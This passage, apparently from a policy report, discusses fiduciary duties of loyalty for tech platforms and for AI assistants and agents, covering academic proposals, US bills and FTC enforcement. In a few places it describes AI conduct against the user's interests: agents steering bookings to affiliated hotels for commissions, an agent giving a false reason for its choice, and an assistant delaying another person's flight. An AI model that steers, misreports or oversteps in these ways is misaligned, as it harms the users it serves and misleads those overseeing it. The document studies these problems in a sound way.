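Balkin describes the three duties in *Fixing Social Media's Grand Bargain* (2018), a paper for the Hoover Institution. Under the duties of care and confidentiality, a company must keep data secure and share it only with others who accept similar obligations. Under the duty of loyalty, it must not profit at its users' expense or create conflicts of interest that would tempt it to do so.

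His main example is the Cambridge Analytica scandal. About 300,000 people logged in to a personality quiz with their Facebook accounts, which gave the quiz's creator access to data on an estimated 87 million people, most of them friends of those who took it. The creator was working for Cambridge Analytica, a consulting company that used the data to target political advertisements. Balkin argues that Facebook failed in all three duties because it did not vet its partners properly or make them accept equivalent obligations, and it let them manipulate its users for profit.

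The duty would also limit what a company does with data it does not share. A social media company could not use what it knows about people to addict them to its service, nor could it run psychological experiments on them that create an unreasonable risk of harm.

Targeted advertising would remain legal under Balkin's proposal. He thinks a company can offer a free service in exchange for data and use the data to choose advertisements, although he admits that this creates a "perpetual conflict of interest". A company would breach its duty if it took information that people had to provide and used it to induce a decision that benefits the company and harms those people. This duty is weaker than English law's no-conflict rule, because it lets the company have a conflict of interest and only forbids exploiting it.

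His proposal still goes well beyond disclosure, because a fiduciary's obligations would apply whatever its privacy policy said. He contrasts it with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which relies heavily on people's consent to particular uses of their data. Each request for consent may seem harmless, and few people can judge the combined risk of agreeing to hundreds of them.

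### The free-speech argument

Balkin also wanted a form of privacy law that would survive a constitutional challenge. A company can argue that collecting, analysing and selling data is speech, which the First Amendment protects. This argument succeeded in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), when the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of pharmacy records in marketing drugs to doctors.

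His answer, developed in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2015), depends on how the company obtained the information. Someone who hears a secret from a stranger in the street can usually publish it, but the First Amendment does not protect a lawyer who publishes the same secret after hearing it from a client. Balkin argues that information exchanged in a relationship of trust is not part of public debate. If a search engine has such a relationship with its users, the government can restrict what it does with their data.

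He and the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain also proposed a voluntary version for doubtful cases. Companies that accepted the duties would be exempt from state privacy regulation. Because no company would have to accept them, the offer should not raise a free-speech problem.

Khan and Pozen call the constitutional advantage "probably chimerical" given the Supreme Court's recent free-speech decisions. Their doubt seems reasonable, because Balkin's argument requires judges to accept that a search engine is enough like a lawyer, and any weakness in that comparison weakens the constitutional defence. The argument is also easier to make about data than about advice, because a rule that an assistant must not favour sponsors regulates the answer itself, though the law already regulates human investment advisers' advice in this way.

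### Duties to users and duties to shareholders

Khan and Pozen's best-known objection is that the directors of these companies already owe fiduciary duties to shareholders. Most large US technology companies were registered in Delaware at the time, and the usual view of Delaware law is that directors must run a company for its shareholders' benefit. Changes that are good for users often cost shareholders money. Facebook could make its site less addictive, show less inflammatory material and collect less data, but each change would threaten its revenue. Khan and Pozen feared that directors would have to breach one duty to fulfil the other. If the law avoided this by putting shareholders first, the duty to users would do little to protect them.

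Tuch (2021), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, replies that this objection confuses the company with its directors. Balkin's proposed duty to users would fall on the company, while the Delaware duty to shareholders falls on the directors. Directors must pursue shareholders' interests within the law, which would include the company's duty to its users. Goldman Sachs and BlackRock, both Delaware companies, already act as fiduciaries for clients while their directors owe duties to shareholders, and the finance industry seems to accept this arrangement.

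Directors also have considerable freedom to decide what benefits shareholders. Under the "business judgment rule", courts presume that directors acted in good faith and in the company's interest. Tuch cites scholars who can find only one case outside corporate takeovers, *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), in which a court faulted directors for failing to maximise profit. Henry Ford had testified that his company existed to do good and only "incidentally to make money".

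Richards and Hartzog (2022) agree in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* that the conflict is manageable. Fiduciary law often ranks conflicting duties. For example, a partner in a law firm owes duties to the other partners, but her duties to clients sometimes take priority.

Suppose a Delaware company offers the investment assistant from the earlier example and could earn $36 million by steering 100,000 customers toward Fund B. Its directors can approve this if no law forbids it. A duty of loyalty to users would bar them from knowingly approving it, even if the expected penalty were only $1 million. Tuch points out that directors who intentionally make a company break its obligations are themselves liable, even if the breach increases profits.

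The objection therefore fails legally, at least if a statute creates the duty. Balkin may have conceded more than he needed to when, as Khan and Pozen report, he assumed in conversation that directors' duties to shareholders would have to be reduced in some respects. But the commercial pressure remains, because directors are liable only for knowing violations, and $36 million gives the company a good reason to adopt the narrowest reading of the duty that its lawyers will defend.

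### A business model built on the conflict

Doctors and lawyers usually earn their fees by serving patients and clients. Khan and Pozen argue that Facebook, whose only paying customers are advertisers, has little reason to put users first. They doubt that it could do so without giving up advertising based on users' behaviour, a step Balkin did not want to require.

Tuch answers that strong self-interest is often the reason for imposing a fiduciary duty. If Facebook cannot act loyally now, the duty would require it to change its practices. He adds that Khan and Pozen already want fundamental changes at these companies, so they should welcome a duty strict enough to force those changes.

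Balkin put more weight on such changes after the critique. In *How to Regulate (and Not Regulate) Social Media* (2020), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he wrote that "business models will have to change" even under modest fiduciary obligations. He still expected most social media companies to depend on advertising revenue.

The comparison with finance helps Tuch less here than it does on directors' duties. US investment advisers can keep many conflicts of interest if they disclose them, as Charles Schwab did after its settlement with the SEC. Most advisers also receive much of their income from clients, so they have some commercial reason to keep clients happy. Finance is evidence that a company can make money under a duty of loyalty, but it is weak evidence about a company whose income comes entirely from third parties.

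Khan and Pozen's objection still applies to a mild duty that allows targeted advertising. A strict duty would answer it, but companies would lose revenue and might charge for services that are now free. The objection applies unevenly to AI assistants, since many deployers already earn money from some users through subscriptions and from others through advertising.

### The comparison with doctors

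Khan and Pozen also think Facebook is a poor match for the professions. Doctors and lawyers apply specialised knowledge to one person's problem, while Facebook gives people access to a communications network. A doctor needs to know a patient's symptoms to treat her, but Facebook could deliver people's messages without tracking them across the internet. It chooses to require that data in exchange for its service.

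Clients in ordinary fiduciary relationships understand and approve the main terms. Critics of the information fiduciary model cite surveys that undermine the claim that Facebook's users consent in this way. More than two thirds did not know that the company collected data to classify their interests, and a large majority did not want personalised advertisements at all.

Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar who had discussed a similar idea a decade before Balkin, replied on his TeachPrivacy blog that the critics took the comparison "far too literally". He had wanted lawmakers to adapt ideas from fiduciary law, not apply it directly. Tuch suggests that large financial companies are a better comparison than doctors, because they too serve many customers and have many conflicts of interest.

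How closely a company must resemble a traditional fiduciary, such as a doctor, depends on who creates the duty. A legislature can require loyalty from any company, even one that doesn't resemble a doctor. Judges usually look for an undertaking or a special relationship of trust, as the UK Supreme Court did with car dealers and the Fifth Circuit did with brokers. A social network that openly sells advertising would struggle to meet either court's test. In *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties*, written for the LPE Project, Feld said that no court had yet recognised an information fiduciary. He thought the idea was useful as a framework for legislation.

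The objection is therefore strong against a duty that judges develop on their own and much weaker against a statute, although Balkin's free-speech defence also depends on the likeness between platforms and traditional fiduciaries. The objection may also be weaker for other services. William Marks, for example, argues that AI assistants fit fiduciary law better than platforms do.

### Vague duties and a stricter alternative

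A rule against behaving like a con artist is not very demanding, since much of what con artists do is already illegal. Khan and Pozen ask what the fiduciary label adds if companies do not have to put users' interests above all others. Tuch agrees that the idea's supporters need to be more specific about what the duty covers and how strict it is.

Richards and Hartzog offer a more demanding version that distinguishes two kinds of loyalty. A lawyer is loyal by following her client's instructions, even when she thinks the client is making a mistake. The trustee of a teenage orphan's money is loyal by acting in the orphan's best interests, which may mean refusing to buy a sports car and paying for college instead. Richards and Hartzog prefer the second kind for digital companies, because users know much less than the companies and have little power to negotiate.

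Under their duty, a company could not design its products or process data in ways that conflict with users' best interests, to the extent that users have exposed themselves to the company. Users could not waive the duty. The law would also presume that certain practices are disloyal unless the company showed otherwise.

The duty would arise when a company invites trust, controls what people see and what happens to their data, and leads them to make themselves vulnerable. It would be strictest for the most powerful companies, while a neighbourhood coffee shop would owe much less. Richards and Hartzog put Apple, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Facebook in the strictest group, and would consider adding companies that use AI to make important decisions about people.

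They also want to make the duty easier to enforce. US federal courts often dismiss privacy cases because the plaintiffs cannot show concrete harm. Richards and Hartzog argue that a breach of loyalty is itself a legal injury, so a user could sue without first proving that she lost money. This would help a user who was steered into Fund B and may never find out what Fund A would have earned her.

Some supporters of a duty of loyalty accept that it is somewhat vague, but so is the duty to take reasonable care, which courts have made more specific case by case. A precise rule also encourages companies to come as close to breaking it as they can. And two of the most important US privacy rules, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches and the FTC's ban on unfair and deceptive practices, are broad standards.

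This is a good answer for the long run, but the early years could be difficult. Regulation Best Interest does not define "best interest" either, and several years later few cases had shown how it applied to a choice like the one between Fund A and Fund B. Until courts settle the meaning, the uncertainty weakens deterrence, as it would have under the 2024 retirement rule. The presumptions Richards and Hartzog suggest would reduce this problem.

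The objection also matters less for product recommendations than for social media. People will disagree about whether watching three hours of funny videos every evening is in someone's best interests, and many would not want a judge to decide. But if two funds differ only in their charges, nearly everyone would say the customer is better off in the cheaper one.

### Would a duty of loyalty displace competition law?

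Khan and Pozen's broadest concern is that a duty of loyalty might lead legislators to believe they had dealt with the problem and lose interest in more ambitious reforms. Khan and Pozen trace many of the harms to Facebook's business model and market dominance, and the duty would leave that dominance intact. Khan had separately examined the case for breaking up such companies so that a platform's owner could not also run other businesses on it.

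Balkin thinks that competition policy and a duty of loyalty each need the other. He wants competition policy to produce many smaller social media companies, and perhaps to separate selling advertisements from showing people content. But these companies would still collect data and could still profit by manipulating their users. A duty of loyalty would apply to all of them.

Legislators never passed such a law, so a prediction about what they would do afterward is hard to test. But the US government sued Google and Facebook for illegal monopoly in late 2020, while proposals for loyalty duties were before Congress, so the proposals at least did not prevent those lawsuits.

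The history of financial advice partly supports Balkin. Before the UK's commission ban, competition between investment providers made advisers' conflict of interest worse. A dozen competing assistants could all take money from the provider of Fund B. But a commission ban cannot address the conflict that arises when a shop owns the assistant that recommends its goods. Khan's approach would help there, because separating the two businesses removes the assistant's reason to favour the shop.

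### The Data Care Act and other bills

The Cambridge Analytica scandal brought the idea to Congress. Democratic senator Brian Schatz raised it with Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, at a hearing in April 2018, and Republican senator John Cornyn suggested the same day that platforms should perhaps be information fiduciaries. That December, Schatz and more than a dozen other Democrats introduced the Data Care Act. Zuckerberg appeared to endorse the general idea in an interview a few months later, according to the Open Markets Institute, where Khan was a fellow.

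Pozen wrote that the bill would put Balkin's scholarship into federal law. The bill gave online services duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality, but it defined loyalty narrowly. It barred a company from using identifying data to benefit itself to a user's detriment only if this would foreseeably cause the user material physical or financial harm, or would be unexpected and highly offensive to a reasonable user.

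The three versions of the duty would probably treat an investment assistant as follows:

| What the deployer does | Balkin | Richards and Hartzog | Data Care Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows a labelled ad for Fund B because the user asked about retirement | Legal | Possibly a breach, if the ad works against her interests | Probably legal |
| Uses her stated fear of losing money to talk her into Fund B | Breach | Breach | Probably a breach, because she loses money |
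| Recommends Fund B to every user because its provider pays | Unclear, because it doesn't use her data | Probably a breach, because the design works against her | Probably legal, because it doesn't use her data |
| Gives her conversation to a company that accepts no similar duties | Breach | Probably a breach | Breach |

A duty that covers only the use of personal data does not clearly cover biased advice, which is a serious gap for an assistant that takes money from sponsors. In practice, biased advice may be hard to separate from the use of personal data, because assistants can respond to personal details without being specifically instructed to, as models did with customers' apparent wealth in the flight experiments.

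Congress did not pass the Data Care Act in 2018, and Schatz reintroduced it several times without success. The New York Privacy Act, a 2019 state bill, addressed the shareholder question directly by ranking a company's duty to consumers above any duty to its owners. It also failed. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act got further in 2022, when a U.S. House committee approved it 53 to 2, but the full House never voted on it. One part of the bill was titled "Duty of Loyalty" but mostly limited the data that companies could collect and use.

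These failures had several causes. A general duty of loyalty probably needed a general federal privacy law, and Congress could not agree on whether such a law should override state laws or let individuals sue. Richards and Hartzog note that the bills with loyalty duties differed widely in what they covered and why, so their supporters were not all backing the same thing. Khan and Pozen's critique also had an effect. Tuch found that scholars had broadly accepted it and that some privacy groups had made their support for a bill depend on how it dealt with the critique's objections.

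Legislators also had another model in laws like the GDPR, which give people rights over their data, such as access and deletion, and impose fixed obligations on companies. *Data Controllers as Data Fiduciaries*, by Reid and Wilson, describes how similar laws spread to Brazil and China, and several US states have passed privacy laws built mainly on such rights. India's 2023 data protection law calls companies "data fiduciaries" but relies mostly on consent and user rights and contains no general duty of loyalty.

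## Proposals for a duty of loyalty in AI assistants

The privacy bills that failed in Congress mostly limited what companies could do with people's data. More recent proposals deal directly with assistants that give biased advice. They also cover AI agents, which answer questions and carry out tasks such as bookings and purchases.

Suppose a user asks a travel assistant to book three nights in Chicago for no more than $250 a night. The assistant finds an independent hotel at $180 a night and a hotel with worse reviews at $230. The second hotel belongs to an affiliate of the deployer and pays the deployer a 15% commission. The assistant books the second hotel without mentioning the first. The user pays $690 instead of $540, and the deployer earns $103.50.

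Genasci Smith and colleagues use a similar example. The user got a room within her budget, so she has little reason to suspect anything. A customer can reject a human adviser's recommendation, but an agent with her card details may finish the booking before she sees it. The chance that she follows the advice (q in the formula from the first section) is then close to 1.

### Where the proposals differ

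Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "AI loyalty" in a paper of that title, when Siri and Alexa were the best-known assistants. In their account, a system is more loyal the more its design minimises conflicts of interest, discloses those that remain and puts the user's interests first. Aguirre, Reiner and colleagues (2021), in *AI Loyalty by Design*, add that the law could require loyalty in appropriate contexts.

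Several more detailed proposals appeared in 2026. In April, Marks argued in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that courts can already hold some deployers to a duty of loyalty. Greenwood's Loyal Agents project, from the same month, would have companies accept the duty by contract. In June, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), which would let people send their own AI agents to large online platforms and would impose duties on those agents. Warner introduced the bill on 21 July, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

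Two more proposals followed in August. Genasci Smith and colleagues at Stanford want Congress to make developers and deployers fiduciaries. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that companies owe their users loyalty whether or not a statute requires it.

| Proposal | Who owes the duty | What triggers it | What it forbids | Can users waive it? | Who enforces it |
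|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | Companies that create assistants | Offering an assistant that acts for users | Designs with avoidable conflicts of interest | Left open | Customers, regulators or courts |
| Marks | Deployer | The assistant's marketing, design and self-presentation, and users' reliance | Self-dealing, kickbacks and exploiting emotional reliance | Not through standard terms | Courts |
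| AI AGENT Act | The agent, with its provider responsible | A user authorises the agent to act on a large platform | Gain at the user's expense, foreseeable harm, and acting against her directions | No | FTC |
| Genasci Smith and colleagues | Developer and deployer | A user delegates a task to the agent | Steering that materially undermines her interests | Left open for steering | Regulators, under a new statute |
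| Greenwood | Any provider that agrees to it | A contract | Letting undisclosed payments influence a recommendation | The contract decides | The user, under contract law |
| Lange | Whoever controls the relevant design | A design that invites lasting reliance | Acting under an unresolved conflict | Not through contract terms | The company's own governance, with independent review |

### When a company owes loyalty

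Marks thinks the information fiduciary proposal failed because digital platforms have no defined purpose, receive little real delegation from users and do not depend on the kind of trust that makes people vulnerable. Companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions, which invites that trust. The system's own words can also create a duty of loyalty. If the travel assistant tells a user that it is her personal travel agent and always looks out for her, the deployer might owe her loyalty even though no employee wrote those words.

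Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that courts would go this far. Agency law requires the client to have direct control over the agent's actions, and users don't have that control over a deployer. But agency is only one kind of fiduciary relationship. Courts can also find one based on how two parties deal with each other, and Marks relies on this wider power.

His argument is plausible for the Chicago booking, because a travel assistant that offers to search for hotels is less obviously a seller than the car dealers in the UK case. But neither a deployer nor its users could know in advance how a particular court would treat the assistant.

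For Lange, a duty of loyalty arises when a company makes an undertaking through the design of its product. An assistant that remembers a user's preferences, invites her to confide in it and is built for months of use creates a stronger undertaking than a tool for a single session. This approach fits companion chatbots well but the hotel case less well, because someone who uses the assistant once can lose the same $150 as a regular user. The 1975 test for retirement advice has the same weakness.

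The AI AGENT Act applies when a user expressly authorises software to act for her on a "large online platform", meaning one with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in a month. The bill would probably cover an agent that books through a major travel site, but not one that only recommends a hotel or deals only with small hotels' own websites. Davis Wright Tremaine also note that the bill does not address agents that control the user's browser and appear to the platform as the user.

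Genasci Smith and colleagues would apply the duty only within the task the user has delegated. They take this limit from ERISA, the retirement law, which makes a company a fiduciary only to the extent that it performs certain functions. They would also start with sectors that already have strict rules, such as health care and finance, so the duty would not at first cover their hotel example.

Responsibility is clear if the deployer wrote the instruction to favour the affiliated hotel and collects the commission, but less clear if the developer trained the preference into the model. Genasci Smith and colleagues would make both companies fiduciaries, which makes it harder for each to blame the other. Lange instead assigns each duty to whichever company controls the relevant decision. His rule seems fairer to a developer that doesn't know what a deployer has put in the system prompt, but a user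 who wanted to complain would have to find out which company controlled the decision.

### What the duty forbids

Under the AI AGENT Act, an agent may not handle a user's purchases in a way that benefits the agent to her detriment, causes her reasonably foreseeable harm, or goes against her directions or reasonable expectations. The Chicago booking would probably break the rule on foreseeable harm, since anyone comparing the two prices could foresee the $150 loss. The rule on benefit has a drafting problem because, read literally, it applies only if the software benefits, and the commission goes to the company.

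A summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) describes the draft's purpose as a duty of loyalty to the user, although the draft never uses the words "loyalty" or "fiduciary". The summary lists travel booking among the intended uses.

Genasci Smith and colleagues divide their duty into four obligations:

- **Disclosure.** The deployer must reveal the commission and its affiliation with the hotel.
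- **No harmful steering.** The agent must not favour the affiliated hotel in a way that materially undermines the user's interests. A difference of $150 on a $540 stay looks material, while a difference of $2 probably would not be.
- **Limits on data.** The deployer may use her travel plans only to make the booking, unless she gives informed consent to something else, such as advertising.
- **Consent to high-stakes actions.** The agent must ask before it takes certain serious steps, for example in financial services. An ordinary hotel booking would probably not count.

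Lange's version is stricter because a conflict of interest is itself a breach, as it is under English law's no-conflict rule. A deployer whose choice depended on the commission would have been disloyal even if the affiliated hotel had been cheaper.

Lange argues that a company must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can, neutralise it if it can't, and stop the activity if neither is possible. The travel deployer could eliminate its conflict by refusing commission and selling its stake in the affiliate. It could try to neutralise the conflict by keeping the commission and the stake out of the ranking and separating the staff who design the assistant from those who negotiate with hotels. Lange is more worried about assistants trained to keep people talking, where the company's interest is closely tied to what the training rewards. That interest is harder to isolate than a hotel commission.

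Aguirre and colleagues also want companies to eliminate clear conflicts. They propose letting users see what an assistant is trying to achieve and preferably adjust it, for example by giving more weight to price than to speed. These settings would help the Chicago traveller only if the commission did not separately influence the result.

Most proposals include disclosure in the duty. Genasci Smith and colleagues list it as an obligation, and Aguirre and colleagues require it for any remaining conflicts of interest. Lange includes a duty of candour that also covers later changes. A deployer that signed a new commission deal, for example, would have to tell existing users. Greenwood's model contract lists disclosure alongside loyalty, care and obedience.

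Marks's three duties are loyalty, care and confidentiality, with no separate duty to disclose. The AI AGENT Act requires real-time records of what the agent did, which the user can ask to see, but it does not expressly require agents to reveal commissions. The record might show that the agent booked a room for $690 without showing that the deployer was paid or that a cheaper hotel was available.

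It matters whether disclosing a commission is an extra requirement or an excuse for being influenced by it. Greenwood summarises loyalty in practice as "no recommendation influenced by vendor compensation without disclosure". Read literally, this would allow the assistant to pick the affiliated hotel because of the commission, as long as it said so. His test for televisions was stricter, because the agent could not let a commission influence its choice even if it disclosed the commission.

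### Can terms of service remove the duty?

A deployer might try to avoid these duties by stating in its terms that the assistant does not act for the user and may favour partners. Marks argues that fiduciary law exists to prevent this, because the company would be encouraging trust while refusing the responsibility that comes with it. Lange adds that the law often treats an undertaking as binding even when a contract disclaims it.

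Of these proposals, the AI AGENT Act most explicitly rules out waivers. Users could not waive its duties through a contract, terms of service "or by any form of user consent". A court would also have to ignore conflicting terms when deciding what a user could reasonably expect. This is stricter than the duty of US investment advisers, whose clients can consent to a conflict of interest after full disclosure. The ban would protect people who click through terms without reading them, but it may also stop a well-informed traveller from accepting an assistant that favours partner hotels in exchange for a free service.

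Greenwood starts from the contract instead of trying to override it. He found that none of the four main assistants' consumer terms accepted a duty of loyalty, and noted that paying for a better tier generally buys more access and capacity without changing the company's legal duties. He proposes that companies building specialised agents on these models promise more in their own terms. A separate file would record the user's instructions, such as spending limits, approved sellers and when the agent must ask for confirmation. If our traveller told the agent to choose the cheapest hotel with good reviews, the affiliated booking would break a specific promise.

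Some software companies already accept duties like these. Those that serve law firms often agree to act as the firms' confidential agents, because a client could lose the legal privilege that keeps its documents secret if they were shared with an ordinary outsider. This is good evidence that the arrangement can work. But law firms can refuse to buy software without such a promise, and someone booking a hotel has much less bargaining power.

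Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents*, which Greenwood wrote after a workshop at Stanford in April 2025, recommends independent audits and simulated purchases to check whether an agent behaves as its contract requires. Consumer Reports already tests products such as dishwashers, and it could also test the agents that recommend them.

### When the assistant belongs to the shop

Suppose the traveller goes to a hotel chain's website, where the chain's assistant offers her a room for $230. She would expect it to sell the chain's rooms, just as a shop assistant sells the shop's jackets. The chain does not betray her if its assistant doesn't mention an independent hotel at $180, but it would break consumer law if the assistant falsely told her that every other hotel was full.

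Large retailers now offer assistants of this kind. *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* (Owens and Law, 2026) quotes Walmart's chief executive telling investors that shoppers who used its assistant, Sparky, spent about 35% more than those who did not. The difference may reflect steering, but people planning a large purchase may also be more likely to ask for help.

Amazon's role is harder to classify. In 2025 it introduced "Buy for Me", an agent that buys goods from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that Amazon does not tell users how its agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives. A shopper might reasonably think that an agent that buys from other sites is looking for the best offer.

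Marks's test handles this distinction well because the test depends on how the assistant presents itself. An assistant that offers to show a chain's rooms is a salesperson, while one that offers to find the best place to stay in Chicago sounds more like an adviser. Greenwood's approach would not hold the chain to an adviser's duties unless it had promised more.

The AI AGENT Act may go further. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, reads the draft as requiring Amazon to make Alexa serve the shopper's interests when she uses it to buy things on Amazon. One argument for holding software to a higher standard than a shop assistant is that software can charge the customer's card directly, while the assistant has to persuade her to pay. But if a store's agent had to put every shopper's interests first, the store could hardly make a profit on anything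 a competitor offered for less. A narrower rule would let the agent favour the store's goods, provided it disclosed this and did not claim to search the whole market.

### Who would pay for a loyal assistant?

The most practical objection is that advertising and commissions pay for free assistants. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the AI AGENT Act to push companies toward subscriptions, flat fees or sponsorship by businesses. The draft lets providers charge users but forbids them from using people's data for advertising or profiling. An ad based on a user's conversation would probably break this rule.

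A free assistant costs users money when they follow its biased recommendations. A traveller who makes two bookings a year like the one in Chicago loses $300, which is more than the $240 annual cost of a $20-a-month subscription. But someone who uses an assistant only for homework or recipes loses little to hotel commissions, and with a subscription she would pay for protection she rarely needs.

Aguirre and colleagues suggest that a company's revenue should depend on whether people use the assistant, not on what it does for them. Apple, for example, could include a loyal version of Siri in the price of an iPhone, or a company could charge a subscription. Aguirre and colleagues admit that loyal assistants might then go mainly to people who can afford them. Greenwood's idea of selling contractual loyalty as a premium service raises the same concern.

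A legal minimum would prevent a market in which only paying customers get honest recommendations. Some deployers might respond by limiting their free versions, as some advisers turned away small accounts when commission became harder to earn. The size of this effect would depend on how much advertising the rule allowed. Deployers could still earn money from clearly separate ads under a ban on paid recommendations, but they would probably earn much less under a ban on all advertising that uses conversations.

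### Can an assistant serve two parties?

No commercial assistant could be loyal if loyalty meant obeying only the user, because an assistant always follows some instructions from others. The developer trains it to refuse dangerous requests, and the deployer may restrict it to helping with travel. Riedl and Desai stress that the deployer is a third party, besides the buyer and the seller, with its own interests.

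A duty of loyalty does not have to stop an assistant from serving both its deployer and its user. A travel company can have its assistant refuse to book illegal accommodation or answer medical questions without gaining at the user's expense. The problem arises when the company uses its control over the assistant to sell the user something worse. Owens and Law give the example of an estate agent who cannot represent both the buyer and the seller because one wants a low price and the other a high one. Many US states do allow this if both clients consent, usually with reduced duties. The comparison with human agents therefore supports a rule about conflicts of interest more than a complete ban on serving two parties.

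Loyalty to the user also needs limits to protect other people. Aguirre and colleagues discuss an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which a man has arranged to have dinner with both his wife and the UN secretary-general on the same evening, at two separate dinners. His assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. They reply that a loyal assistant should reflect the user's own manners and values, within some fixed ethical limits. For instance, a hotel agent should not make false complaints to get its user a refund.

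### What counts as the user's interest?

Owens and Law would require an assistant to find the cheapest flight that fits the traveller's criteria. This works if she has listed everything she cares about. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than she expected. The assistant may have taken a bribe or misunderstood "good".

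Goodman worries that an assistant's plausible mistake about a shopper's preferences will be hard to tell apart from self-interest. People weigh price against quality, convenience, status and ethics, often without being able to say how. Owens and Law answer that if companies cannot ensure their agents act in good faith, that is an argument against releasing the agents. This is a fair reply to a company that says it can't control its software, but it doesn't help determine what a particular shopper would prefer.

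Aguirre and colleagues suggest distinguishing clear disloyalty from imperfect service. An assistant is disloyal if it chooses a worse hotel because of a kickback, but it has only served the user badly if it guesses wrongly about whether she prefers a gym or a quiet room. The duty of loyalty could cover the first kind of failure and leave the second to the duty of care.

A regulator could then use a swap test to detect disloyalty without deciding which hotel is best. Even if a good New York hotel might be hard to define, the $103.50 payment to the deployer should not change the assistant's answer.

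### Hidden breaches and small losses

Genasci Smith and colleagues think private lawsuits would not be enough, even if Congress gave users the right to bring them, because losses like the $150 are small and hard to notice. Many companies' terms also require customers to bring disputes individually to a private arbitrator, which rules out class actions. Such clauses could weaken Marks's proposal, because a court might uphold them even if it refused to let the same terms remove the duty of loyalty.

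Public enforcement could make the penalty large enough to deter steering. The AI AGENT Act requires the FTC to treat each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines. Suppose the deployer steers 10,000 travellers to affiliated hotels. The travellers together lose $1.5 million, and the deployer earns about $1.04 million. A fine of $500 per user would total $5 million, so steering would pay only if the deployer thought its chance of being caught was below about 21%.

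The provider would be responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations by its agents. This standard suits commercial steering, because a payment built into the ranking affects many bookings, while a single odd choice may be an error. The provider would also have to take reasonable measures to make its agents comply. If it failed to do so, the FTC could remove it from the register required for agents to use large platforms' interfaces.

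Registration might add less protection than it seems to. The FTC could let companies register by declaring their own compliance. A certificate from a recognised private body would also create a presumption that the agent complied, which the FTC would have to rebut. The certifier would not be allowed to get most of its revenue from one provider or platform, but it could still depend on the industry as a whole, which would give it a reason to be lenient.

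Records would help investigators, though Goodman warns that agents cannot yet reliably explain why they acted. An agent could record that it chose the Chicago hotel for its location when the commission was the deciding factor. A swap test could expose the false explanation.

Genasci Smith and colleagues would also require companies to report serious incidents to the FTC, including financial damage and major departures from users' instructions. They cite an agent that books an expensive partner hotel as the sort of harm other reporting laws would miss. Reporting should help with accidents, but a company that steers users on purpose has little reason to report itself.

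### Alternatives to a general duty of loyalty

*Warner Drops the AI AGENT Act* (Nair, 2026) reports that the FTC considers existing law sufficient, a position the bill directly challenges. The FTC's position has some force, because consumer protection law already covers false claims and hidden endorsements, and a company can comply more easily with a rule to label payments than with one to serve everyone's best interests. Travellers who see the label can switch to another assistant, or keep the free one if they are happy with partner hotels.

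Aguirre and colleagues reply that companies tend either to bury such notices in long terms or to show so many that people dismiss them, as with privacy pop-ups in Europe. Agents make the problem worse, because a traveller whose agent works without supervision may have no chance to read the notice. Even if she learns that her assistant receives commissions, she still does not know about the $180 hotel.

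Others would go further and stop the payments, as BEUC proposed for financial advice. Among the AI proposals, Aguirre and colleagues' revenue rule comes closest to this, since it would prohibit income that depends on which hotel the assistant picks. Marks would also bar kickbacks where a fiduciary relationship exists.

Paying the same 15% commission on every hotel would still give the deployer an incentive to recommend the affiliated hotel, since it would earn $103.50 from that booking and $81 from the independent one. A flat $10 fee for every booking would remove that incentive, but the deployer would still share in the affiliated hotel's profits, so a ban on paid recommendations would also need a rule on self-preferencing.

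### What regulators could do now

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive and unfair business practices, and the FTC can apply it to AI assistants without a new statute. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. If the travel deployer advertised that its assistant always found the best deal, the FTC would have a strong case that the hidden preference for affiliated hotels was deceptive. Even without such advertising, failing to disclose the preference could be deceptive if reasonable users would assume the assistant was impartial.

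A practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Small losses to many people can be substantial, so a loss of $150 to each of ten thousand travellers could qualify. The travellers could hardly avoid a loss they could not see. The deployer would probably argue that commissions funded a useful free service. The FTC could answer that the deployer could have provided the service without hiding the cheaper hotel.

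Genasci Smith and colleagues see a possible basis for such cases in the FTC's recent actions against manipulative website designs. But the agency's earlier AI cases mostly concerned exaggerated marketing, such as DoNotPay's claims about its "AI lawyer", so its approach to biased agents is largely untested. The Endorsement Guides also fit agents awkwardly because they assume that a consumer sees a recommendation and decides how much weight to give it, whereas an agent may book a room without presenting one.

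The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 unless the company has broken a specific rule or order. The AI AGENT Act would change this by treating a violation as a breach of an FTC rule. The US Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the president can dismiss the agency's commissioners, and Goodman is concerned that the government of the day could therefore use a register of approved agents to favour some companies over others.

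In early December 2026, New York's Department of Financial Services asked firms about the benefits and risks of AI agents in finance for consumers, and what safeguards the firms might use. The request imposes no new duties, but Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026) reports that the answers will inform future policy.

The department's authority covers the banks, insurers and other financial firms it licenses. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York’s Financial Regulator Turns its Attention to Agentic Commerce*, a law firm's analysis of earlier remarks by the department's head, predicts that the department will hold these firms responsible when an agent arranges one of their products. If the travel assistant signed the user up for an expensive loan to pay for her hotel, the department could question the lender, but it would have much less power over the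 travel company that chose the hotel.

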